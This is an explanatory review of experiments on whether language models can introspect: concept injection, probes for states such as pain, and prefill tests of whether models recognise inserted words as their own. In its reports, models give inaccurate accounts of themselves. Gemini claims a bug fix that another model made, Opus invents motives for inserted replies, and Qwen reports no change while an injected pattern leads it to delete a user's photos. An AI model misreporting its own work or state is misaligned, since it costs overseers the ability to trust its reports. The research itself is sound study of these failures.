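A tester can change a melting point halfway through a model's reasoning because the model has written it down. When a model says that it keeps thinking about the sea, that thought, if it exists, is in the activations, so the tester can't change it by editing the text. The model could write the sentence without having the thought, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. Follow-up questions don't help much, since the answers may come from the same training text.

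Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests whether a model's statements about its inner state depend on that state. The method, called concept injection, adds the activation pattern of a known concept to the model while it is running. If the model's statements about itself change to match the concept, they depend on its inner state.

### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

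| Criterion | What it requires | A statement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | "I carried the 1", from Claude, when the trace of its addition showed another method |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state did | "I am a transformer-based language model", which is true, but which the model learned to say in training |
| Internality | The model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output | "Someone has tricked me into breaking my rules", from a model that has noticed how odd its last few replies were |
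| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before describing it | "I am thinking about love", after someone has stimulated the neurons that make it say "love" |

By the definition used here, a statement that is accurate and grounded is a report, and a thermometer can produce one. Metacognitive representation also requires that the model register something about its own state as well as respond to it, just as Sellars's speaker must know what her words are a sign of.

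Lindsey concedes that the experiments don't show this directly, but they do make it harder for a model to answer correctly without noticing anything. If someone stimulates the "love" neurons and asks what the model is thinking about, it may say "love" only because the stimulation pushes it towards that word. If the question is whether it notices an unexpected thought, that push doesn't by itself make it answer "yes".

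### How researchers inject a concept

To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. Lindsey did the same with other words and subtracted their average, which leaves whatever distinguishes bread from words in general:

pattern = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

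Suppose a layer has only three activations, which are 4, 1 and 2 for "bread" and average 1, 1 and 3 for other words. Subtracting the averages from the values for "bread" gives the pattern 3, 0 and −1. At strength 2, the researcher doubles the pattern and adds 6, 0 and −2 to the layer's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A second model judged the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that writes "bread" before reporting a thought about bread may have inferred the thought from its own reply.

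The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't get the answer from the text. Some other tests of introspection lack this safeguard. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple programs that saw only the input predicted the labels about as well as the models did. When Singh and colleagues used labels that no longer matched the content of the sentences, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the more common label.

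### What Claude Opus 4.1 detected

Lindsey tested 50 randomly chosen words on several Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the layers and at the best strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. If its true false-alarm rate were 3%, it would get through 100 trials without a false alarm only about one time in twenty.

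Some of the failures show why the order of statements in a reply matters. After an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another trial, it denied detecting a thought, mentioned amphitheaters in the next sentence, then called this odd and reversed its answer. At high injection strengths, the concept dominated the reply and Claude stopped answering the question.

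Lindsey also injected random patterns. These had to be much stronger before Claude detected any, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for them followed no obvious rule. Lindsey suspects that Claude made up the words, though it may still have been right that something had happened.

To check whether injections simply make Claude agreeable, Lindsey made the same injections before unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers "no". The number of "yes" answers did not rise. Claude might also have claimed to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore gave it another way to bring the concept up, by inviting it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of the injections.

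Much of even a successful reply is unverified. After an injection of "constellations", Claude wrote that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. After "algorithms", it described a light coming on in a dark room full of tools. The experiment confirms only that there was an injection and that Claude named it correctly. Orion, the vividness and the light are unconfirmed, and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments. The same applies to replies in which Claude claimed an emotional response. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which parts of a reply are verified.

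### A push towards "yes"

Opus 4.1 passed the test with unrelated questions, but a smaller model failed it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected a thought there. After a correction for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to be right 97.3% of the time at the best setting. The researchers then repeated the injections but asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections pushed those answers towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount at every setting, so the model's "yes" was no evidence that it had detected anything.

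A question about breathing underwater may be too easy a control for larger models, because they know firmly that the answer is "no". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also used control questions closer to the real one. At one of the settings where Qwen3-235B did well, an injection led it to claim that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It claimed to detect an injected thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards answering "yes" explains only part of the result there. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

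*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes how a model comes to answer "yes". The base version of Gemma 3 27B, trained only to predict text, claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. We would expect this from a model that relies only on what it has learned about how people talk about their thoughts. In OLMo, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, which taught it to answer "no" by default. In the finished version of Gemma, features that respond to an injection suppress later features that promote "no".

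When an injection removes a "no", Gemma seems to be responding to a departure from normal, in whichever direction, rather than showing the same bias again. If a pattern simply pushed the model towards "yes", its reverse should push the model towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between the two patterns, first one way round and then the other. In 23.3% of the pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times.

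### Noticing that something is wrong

Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's trials, "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same occasions. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues also note that a one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large. Such a rule would detect many injections without any self-knowledge.

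How damaging this is depends on what we want the detection to prove. Someone who feels strange after taking the wrong pill has noticed something about herself, even if she wrongly thinks her lunch caused it. But a model that can't tell an injection from an odd prompt has not shown that it monitors the activations themselves, and we could not trust it to say what had been done to it.

Models are also much worse at identifying an injected thought than at detecting one. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", whereas answers based on a faint detection of the concept should have been close to the right one.

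Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses. It may guess right because the injection makes it more likely to mention the concept, whatever the question. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. The testers wrote the claim of detection themselves, beginning the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and leaving it only the concept's name to fill in. After an injection of "lightning", two models ranked "lightning" first among all possible next words. Without the injection, both ranked it below 18,000th. The two models completed 49 of 101 and 93 of 99 such sentences correctly.

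### Asking after the injection has stopped

An injection that continues during the reply can influence the words directly. To avoid this, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a prewritten opening exchange, then stopped the injection before asking their question. The injection could then affect the answer only through traces left in the model's stored computations.

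With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document hardly raised the probability of "yes" when there was no injection, which suggests that it did not simply make the model more likely to say "yes" regardless. Even without the document, a strong signal for "yes" appeared in the later layers, but the last two or three layers weakened it.

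It is less clear why the document helped. When the question was vaguer, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than the explanation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen also did about as well when the prompt falsely said researchers had retrained it towards a concept, which suggests that it could not identify what they had done.

The injection barely changed answers to plain factual control questions, but it shifted answers to ones that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, those answers shifted more than the answer about the injection did. An injection may therefore shift any answer that a model gives with low confidence, and models have little basis for confident answers about their own thoughts.

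That would not explain how Qwen could tell the concepts apart. The researchers gave it a numbered list of concepts and read its choice from a late layer. Qwen chose correctly 99.9% of the time when the injected concept was "programming" and 89% of the time when it was "death", but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that traces of an injection could make a word more likely without the model recognising anything.

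### Sham injections

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, paired each altered run with a sham run in which nothing had changed. Ferrara also planned to compare the altered runs with random alterations that disrupted the model's output just as much, and with a copy of the model that saw only the visible text. The tests covered eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters.

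The main score is the chance that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and over 11,216 pairs the models scored about 0.5007. Yet simple probes could tell from the activations whether a run had been altered, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model that Ferrara had trained for the task got all 200 test trials right, so a model could learn to report this information, but models without this training did not. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer but stated lower confidence after a real alteration.

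Ferrara acknowledges that the random alterations were properly matched in only one model, and that the text-only comparison used a weak reader. These flaws matter less than they would in a positive result, because such controls help to find other explanations for apparent successes, and the models could not even tell real alterations from shams. The more serious limitation is that all eight models were small, whereas the two in which Lederman and Mahowald found detection had 235 and 405 billion parameters. Still, some small models do well on tests of this kind that ask where the injection was.

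### Finding the altered word

The same Llama 3.1 8B whose "yes" answers were uninformative could often identify which of ten sentences Hahami and colleagues had altered. At the best setting it was right 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A general push towards "yes" can't explain this result, because the model had to answer with a sentence's number.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of the network that produce such answers. They gave three models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model could not learn anything from its own reply and nobody had to judge it.

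On average, the three models found the right word in 44 to 66% of the trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89% of the trials without one. The concepts used were those that had worked best in earlier trials, so an ordinary concept would probably do worse. When the list included the concept's word but nothing was injected, the models rarely chose it, so they were not just responding to a word that stood out.

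A group of 32 attention heads, called "gate heads", affects whether the model reports an injection. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which word it names. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from one trial with the router heads' outputs from another, the answer usually matched the router heads' trial. When they reset the gate heads to their no-injection state, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried the location. Redirecting the router heads' attention to a different word made that word the most frequent answer, though less reliably in Gemma.

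Like the replacement of Texas with California, this is good evidence for grounding, because the answer depends on the altered state and we can trace part of the path from that state to the answer. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting a disturbance can itself count as introspection if the report meets the other criteria.

These criteria may take very little to meet in this task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple probe to find which of nine sentences they had altered in OLMo 3 32B. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself performed at chance. By the end of the base model's training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

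An injection causes a change that spreads through the network whether or not the network has learned anything. The injected patterns in this test were also four times the size of a typical activation. A model that learns to detect such a large change may still be unable to tell how it solved a problem or whether it minds being switched off. Rubin and colleagues add that the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information.

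### Seen or thought

A model that takes images as input can also mistake an inner state for something it sees. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models for this. Each model had to name the main object in an image, say whether it detected an injected thought, and name the thought. The prompt explained that the thought was separate from the image.

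With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept, without also claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. When the researchers made the same injections but asked for the first word that came to mind, Gemma gave the concept only 3.3% of the time, so the injection alone does not explain the higher rate. Four of the other models did no better when asked about their thoughts than in this control, and one could not follow the control's instructions.

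Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object, although Gemma usually named the object correctly. With real photographs, the rate fell from 41.7% to 1.9%. A lobby robot nearly always has something in view, so we may learn little about the robot from the result with the grey image.

Gemma also confused the two sources. Even with the grey image, it reported seeing the injected concept in 22.7% of trials, and doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%. When the researchers injected a pattern taken from pictures of pizza at the positions where Gemma processes the image, it described pizzas in a photograph of zebras. Gemma also made the opposite mistake. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects. These reported thoughts were associations, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty"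 for a dog.

The researchers then asked for ordinary captions, without mentioning thoughts. Injected objects appeared in up to 87% of the captions for photographs that did not contain them. So if the lobby robot says "I can see someone waiting by the lift", the words "I can see" are weak evidence that the camera was the source, and covering the lens would be a better test.

### Pain and happiness

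Concepts like bread and lightning are convenient to inject, but people care more about whether a model would tell them it was in pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found an activation pattern that distinguishes descriptions of pain from those of other bodily sensations, fear and sadness. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected this pattern into three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked whether anything had changed.

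Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. The models named it in at most 1.9% of trials when the injection stayed active during the question and answer, at about the strength the original researchers used. But the pattern strongly affected Qwen's choices. It deleted a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80 to 83% of trials, compared with 16 to 29% when Ferrara injected sadness. Just before the model answered, a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly, and two smaller models learned to report the pattern after a little training.

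The pattern called "pain" may represent something else. When Ferrara had models complete sentences ending in "I feel", the pattern brought out words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never words for physical pain. The probe shows that the patterns for pain and sadness remain distinct, but not that either is a feeling. If the state was something other than pain, a model would be right not to call it pain. But a wrong label can't explain why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B reported that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports.

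Asking a model for a numeric rating doesn't ensure that its answer tracks its internal state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four states, including happiness, interest and focus, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every turn of 100 ten-turn conversations, they recorded the probe readings and asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9. As the conversations went on, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell.

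Where the ratings had a clear positive relation to the probe readings, readings taken after the question accounted for 13.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with only 2% for readings taken before it. The question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much, so the change may have more to do with preparing to give a short answer than with mood. In either case, a rating is poor evidence of the model's state before the question.

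The ratings depended on the activations. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the pattern for a state, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 cases. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three in only 9 of the 32 cases, and larger models did no better. A model's rating of its happiness may therefore depend on an inner state without being specifically about happiness.

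### What one unprompted sentence is worth

These experiments involve direct questions, and most of the prompts warn the model that someone may have altered it. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. The model said "yes" 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with an injection at the layer and strength that had worked best before. A "yes" was therefore only about twice as likely after an injection. If we had put the chance of an injection at 1% beforehand, a "yes" would raise it to about 2%. Only 2 of the 50 replies contained anything that suggested introspection.

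Unprompted remarks are even harder to evaluate, because we don't know either of those rates for them. Ferrara tried to record remarks that models volunteered about themselves, but obtained no complete pair of altered and sham runs to compare. If a chatbot says mid-conversation that it feels uneasy, the remark could come from its training text, the tone of the user's messages or a state inside it, and the remark alone should hardly change our opinion about which.

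A model's denial is no more reliable. Qwen2.5-32B reported no change while the injected pattern was altering its choices, and the related coding model answered "no" while its later layers carried a strong signal for "yes". Developers therefore can't treat a model's failure to report an inner state as evidence that the state is absent.

An unprompted sentence can still be a good reason to examine the activations. To treat it as evidence in its own right, researchers would need to know how often that model produced it in similar conversations with and without the state, and to rule out that the model was responding to its own earlier text. Models may sometimes draw on their earlier states without being asked to introspect, as Lindsey found when asking them whether they had meant to say a word that someone else had inserted.

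## Inserted replies: whether a model can tell its own words from words supplied to it

People who say the wrong word usually know at once that they didn't mean to say it. A language model has less evidence about which words are its own, because it receives its earlier words as input, just like a user's. Only the turn markers show whose words they are, and anyone who controls the input can put words the model didn't write into its turn. Researchers call such text a prefill, whether it replaces an earlier reply or begins one that the model then continues.

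The model also stores activations for each token, but these depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same whether the model picked "bread" or a researcher typed it. The model's best clue is the probability it gave the word just before the word appeared. If that probability was one in a million, someone else almost certainly supplied the word, but if it was 60%, nothing in the network can show who did.

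A model could judge whether a reply was its own in two ways. It could reread the conversation and estimate what it would have said, which another model could do about as well. Or it could compare the reply with what it had been about to say, which would require access to its own earlier state.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey designed an experiment to tell these two methods apart. Lindsey gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it thought of on reading it. Instead of letting Claude answer, Lindsey inserted a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", as its reply, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude usually said that it had been an accident.

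That answer is correct, but it isn't evidence of introspection, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" was an odd reply. Lindsey therefore kept the text the same and changed Claude's earlier state, injecting the concept of the inserted word while Claude processed the sentence before the reply. Claude then disowned the word less often, but only when the injection was in a layer slightly past the middle of the network.

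The drop was larger than when Lindsey injected the concept of some other word, so a disturbance alone doesn't explain it. There was no similar drop when Lindsey injected the concept after the reply, while Claude processed the follow-up question. If thinking about bread just made Claude more willing to accept "bread", the later injection should also have caused a drop.

A model that only reread the text should have given the same answer with and without the injection, because the text was identical. Claude's answer therefore seems to depend on its state before the reply. It is less clear whether that state was an intention to say the word. The injection may have made the sentence seem connected with bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. Claude would still be consulting earlier activations, but they would represent what it had read rather than what it had intended to say. Two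 details make an intention more likely. Lindsey had recorded each concept's pattern when Claude was about to talk about that concept. And in a related test, Claude could often repeat a sentence exactly despite an injection, so an injection does not necessarily change what it reads.

When Claude accepted an inserted word, it invented a reason for it. In one case the reason was plausible enough for Claude to state it with confidence. With "bread", Claude offered an explanation, seemed to find it bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey counted such replies as accepting the word, which makes the drop look somewhat larger. The injection can explain why Claude took the word for its own, but the reasons Claude gave described a train of thought that had not produced the word.

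Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it more weakly. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for the two tasks, and suggests that attention heads may compare a reply with what the earlier activations predicted.

### How trained assistants react to their own text

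A model might also respond differently to its own words without being able to say that they are its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. If four tokens are equally likely, H is about 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.17.

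Five open chatbots, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, each answered the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and each was most certain when reading its own. If this were only because one model wrote more predictable prose, all five should have been most certain when reading that model's answers.

This difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. It also depended on training. A version of OLMo trained only to predict text showed no difference. After training on example replies, OLMo was more certain about its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. After further training, the difference also appeared for text in the user's turn and text with no turn markers.

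Asvin G. and Lindsey call this recognition, but part of it may be closer to familiarity. They added single tokens to a conversation and found that the change in entropy roughly followed a simple rule:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

S is the surprise of the token that arrived (minus the logarithm of its probability), and a and β are constants. For example, with invented values of 0.1 for a, 0 for β and 0.5 for the entropy H, a token with a surprise of 2.5 would raise the entropy by about 40%. The value of a was similar for web text and chat, but β was strongly negative in chat, so the entropy fell there even after a token as surprising as expected. Strengthening the model's internal representation of surprise also raised its entropy. Another model's answer contains more words that the model reading it would not have chosen, so it should leave that model less certain. This could happen even if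 the model represents nothing about who wrote the answer.

### Swapping what the model remembers of the question

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether researchers had written the start of its answer. They told it the chance was 50%, and had it answer a question, examine the answer and give a verdict. In one example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and inserted the opening "Haggis is". In the five subjects where short insertions reliably worked, Llama gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 56 to 99%.

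The researchers then replaced the stored computations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. In the reverse test, Llama chose a food freely, and swapping in the computations from the haggis request made it wrongly classify its opening as inserted. The researchers produced this false alarm in all eight subjects they tried, counting a subject as a success if the swap worked at any of several moments. Swapping at the first generated token worked in five.

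The swap worked even after Llama had finished its answer and was about to examine it, so Llama seems to have compared the answer with something it had computed and stored while reading the user's request. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this as the model's intention. But those stored computations are also all that Llama has of the request, so swapping them may have changed its memory of the question. "Haggis is" would be a strange way to begin an answer about any food, but an ordinary one if Llama remembered being asked about haggis. Asking Llama to repeat the request after the swap would help distinguish the two explanations.

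Only the part of the swap outside the representations of surprise and entropy changed the verdict. A model's lower certainty after foreign text therefore seems to have a different cause from its statement that the text is foreign, and one can occur without the other.

Llama's explanations are doubtful even when its verdict is right. In one transcript, it correctly said that someone had inserted its opening, citing a phrase about a summer sky as "slightly more elaborate" than its usual language. The instructions had told it to look for changes of style, so the explanation may have come from them. In the swap experiment, style can't explain why the verdict changed, because a late swap left the whole answer unchanged.

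### Eight models and their preferences

Haggis and "bread" stand out because they don't fit the request. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested insertions that do fit. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether one prefers tea or coffee, asked each in seven wordings, and kept those on which a model chose the same option every time. They then inserted an argument for the other option as the start of the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or a complete earlier reply. Afterward they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its words, requiring an immediate answer of "me" or "not me".

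Their main score gives equal weight to both kinds of trial:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own text claimed + share of inserted text disowned)

A model that always answers "me" scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on their type, and never denied writing its own text, so it scored about 55 to 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, did considerably better. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) almost never denied authorship.

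In these trials, each model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers told it which option to favour. The answer "not me" therefore meant that the model had not produced the words in this conversation. To make the insertions harder to spot, Wang and colleagues had the models write them again after seeing five of their own ordinary replies.

| Model and type of insertion | Disowned at first | Disowned after imitation |
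|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5, opening of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, whole earlier reply | 9% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 89% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, opening of the answer | 66% | 3% |

The Claude models relied heavily on style. When a different model rephrased the inserted text, the odds that Opus disowned it were nearly five times as high. Rephrasing made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was more likely to disown text that argued against its usual preference. The researchers also rewrote the insertions as pirate talk. Sonnet disowned 99.7% of these and Opus 93.2%, but DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 as its own.

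How the question was asked also had a large effect. In a comparison using inserted reasoning, Opus scored 72% with the standard question and 96% when it could reason before answering. It did worse when the question did not mention that someone might have inserted text. When Wang and colleagues gave 14 models conversations with a replaced reply and asked them to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever pointed out the replacement. A model's failure to object is therefore very weak evidence that it wrote the text in its turn.

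### Judging authorship by success

With records of longer tasks, the models' answers often depended on factors mostly unrelated to authorship. Opus 4.5 scored 80% on coding tasks and about 52% on ordinary chats, whereas GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Reasoning before answering had helped Opus a lot with preferences, but it lowered Opus's score on the coding tasks to 52%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding record as their own if the task had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed a bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. "I remember the whole thinking process", it wrote, and described the changes to the code. Opus 4.6 instead disowned almost every coding record, including most of its own successes.

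A model could also answer correctly for a trivial reason. The test software had added a hidden tag to some of the messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited the tag as proof that it had not written them. When Opus disowned inserted reasoning in the preference questions, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual format, typically the visible tag that opened the reasoning. But some of Opus's unaltered replies began with the same visible tag, and it rarely disowned its own replies, so the tag may not be why it disowned the inserted reasoning.

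### Remembering who supplied a word

Psychologists call the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination "reality monitoring". Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of it for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In some trials, the model was given a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others, it was given only the first word and had to supply a second. It was then asked where the second word had come from.

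When asked immediately, all six models correctly identified every word they had supplied. They did less well with words they had been given, largely because they misread them. Sometimes a model wrote a different word from the one it was given, and it was then much more likely to say that the word was its own. This counts as a mistake under the test's rules, but it is understandable, because if the user supplies "chair" and the model writes "lamp", then "lamp" did come from the model.

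Most of the models were more than 95% accurate on words they had copied correctly. Results from the smallest, Gemma 3 12B, show that misreading isn't the whole explanation. When Ranjan and colleagues spread the steps of a trial over several messages, the share of words it misread fell from 63% to 10%. But its accuracy on the words it had copied correctly also fell, from 100% to 53.5%, little better than guessing.

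In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about where the words had come from.

| Condition | Own words correct | Given words correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Told after each answer whether it was right | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models tended to attribute their own words to the user. People make the same kind of mistake with word pairs, often remembering a word they imagined as one they saw. One version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback removed the overall bias towards the user but hardly changed average accuracy, so the models as a group had only shifted their guesses. The effect of feedback varied widely between individual models.

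Misreading no longer explained the errors. Without feedback, the models correctly judged 79.1% of the given words they had copied correctly and 67.9% of those they had misread. On average, they were as confident when wrong as when right.

### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found that most models wrongly claim other people's words, while Ranjan and colleagues found that models wrongly attribute their own words to someone else. A difference between the tasks could explain this. In a prefill test, the turn markers falsely label inserted text as the model's, so a model that relies on them will claim everything in its turn, as DeepSeek did with the pirate talk. In the word-pair test, nothing was inserted. The model's replies contain both words the user gave it and words it came up with, but only the user's words also appear in the user's message, so a model could answer every question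 by checking the conversation. Its errors after a delay are therefore failures to find or use information in the text, and are weak evidence about whether it can access its earlier intentions.

The prefill studies also differ in how conspicuous the inserted words are and in how the models are questioned. Claude usually disowned a random word such as "bread", but Opus 4.5 missed most inserted arguments for coffee over tea. Lindsey's follow-up question suggested that there might have been an accident. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was an even chance of an insertion and had it examine its answer first, while Wang and colleagues usually demanded an immediate answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey also measured Llama's detection on subjects where they already knew it worked. Given these differences, the detection rates don't conflict, but they can't be combined into a general figure for how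 well models recognize their own words. The studies also tested different models, and the word-pair test included none of the Claude models that did best with prefills.

### "I said that because..."

A model often accepts words that someone else put in its turn, so it may also explain them. In one trial, Wang and colleagues inserted a reply in which Opus 4.5 appeared to prefer a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden. Asked for a final answer, Opus chose the wildflowers and added, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." But Opus had not chosen the first answer in that conversation. The inserted reply favoured the lawn because the researchers had asked for an argument for it, and Opus gave a motive that would have made sense if the answer had been its own.

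How much we learn when a model claims or disowns a reply depends on its error rates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone inserted the opening of an answer by Opus 4.5. At the rates Wang and colleagues found with their standard question, an answer of "not me" would be strong evidence of an insertion. An answer of "me" would lower the chance only to about 39%, because Opus 4.5 also claims 65% of inserted openings. For a whole earlier reply, "me" would lower it to about 48%. On the coding records, even "not me" from Opus 4.6 would be weak evidence, because it disowned most of its own work as well.

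An invented motive can still contain a good argument. Suppose someone edits the lobby robot's record so that it appears to have said "the lift is broken". Asked why, the robot might say that the display was dark and nobody answered the call button. If both are true, they are good reasons to think the lift is broken, but the sentence is in the record because someone put it there. The operator can discover the edit by checking a log of which words the model generated. If there is no log, a tester can put "the lift is working" in the robot's turn in a copy of the conversation and ask the same question. If the robot defends that sentence just as readily, its explanations are poor evidence of why it said anything.
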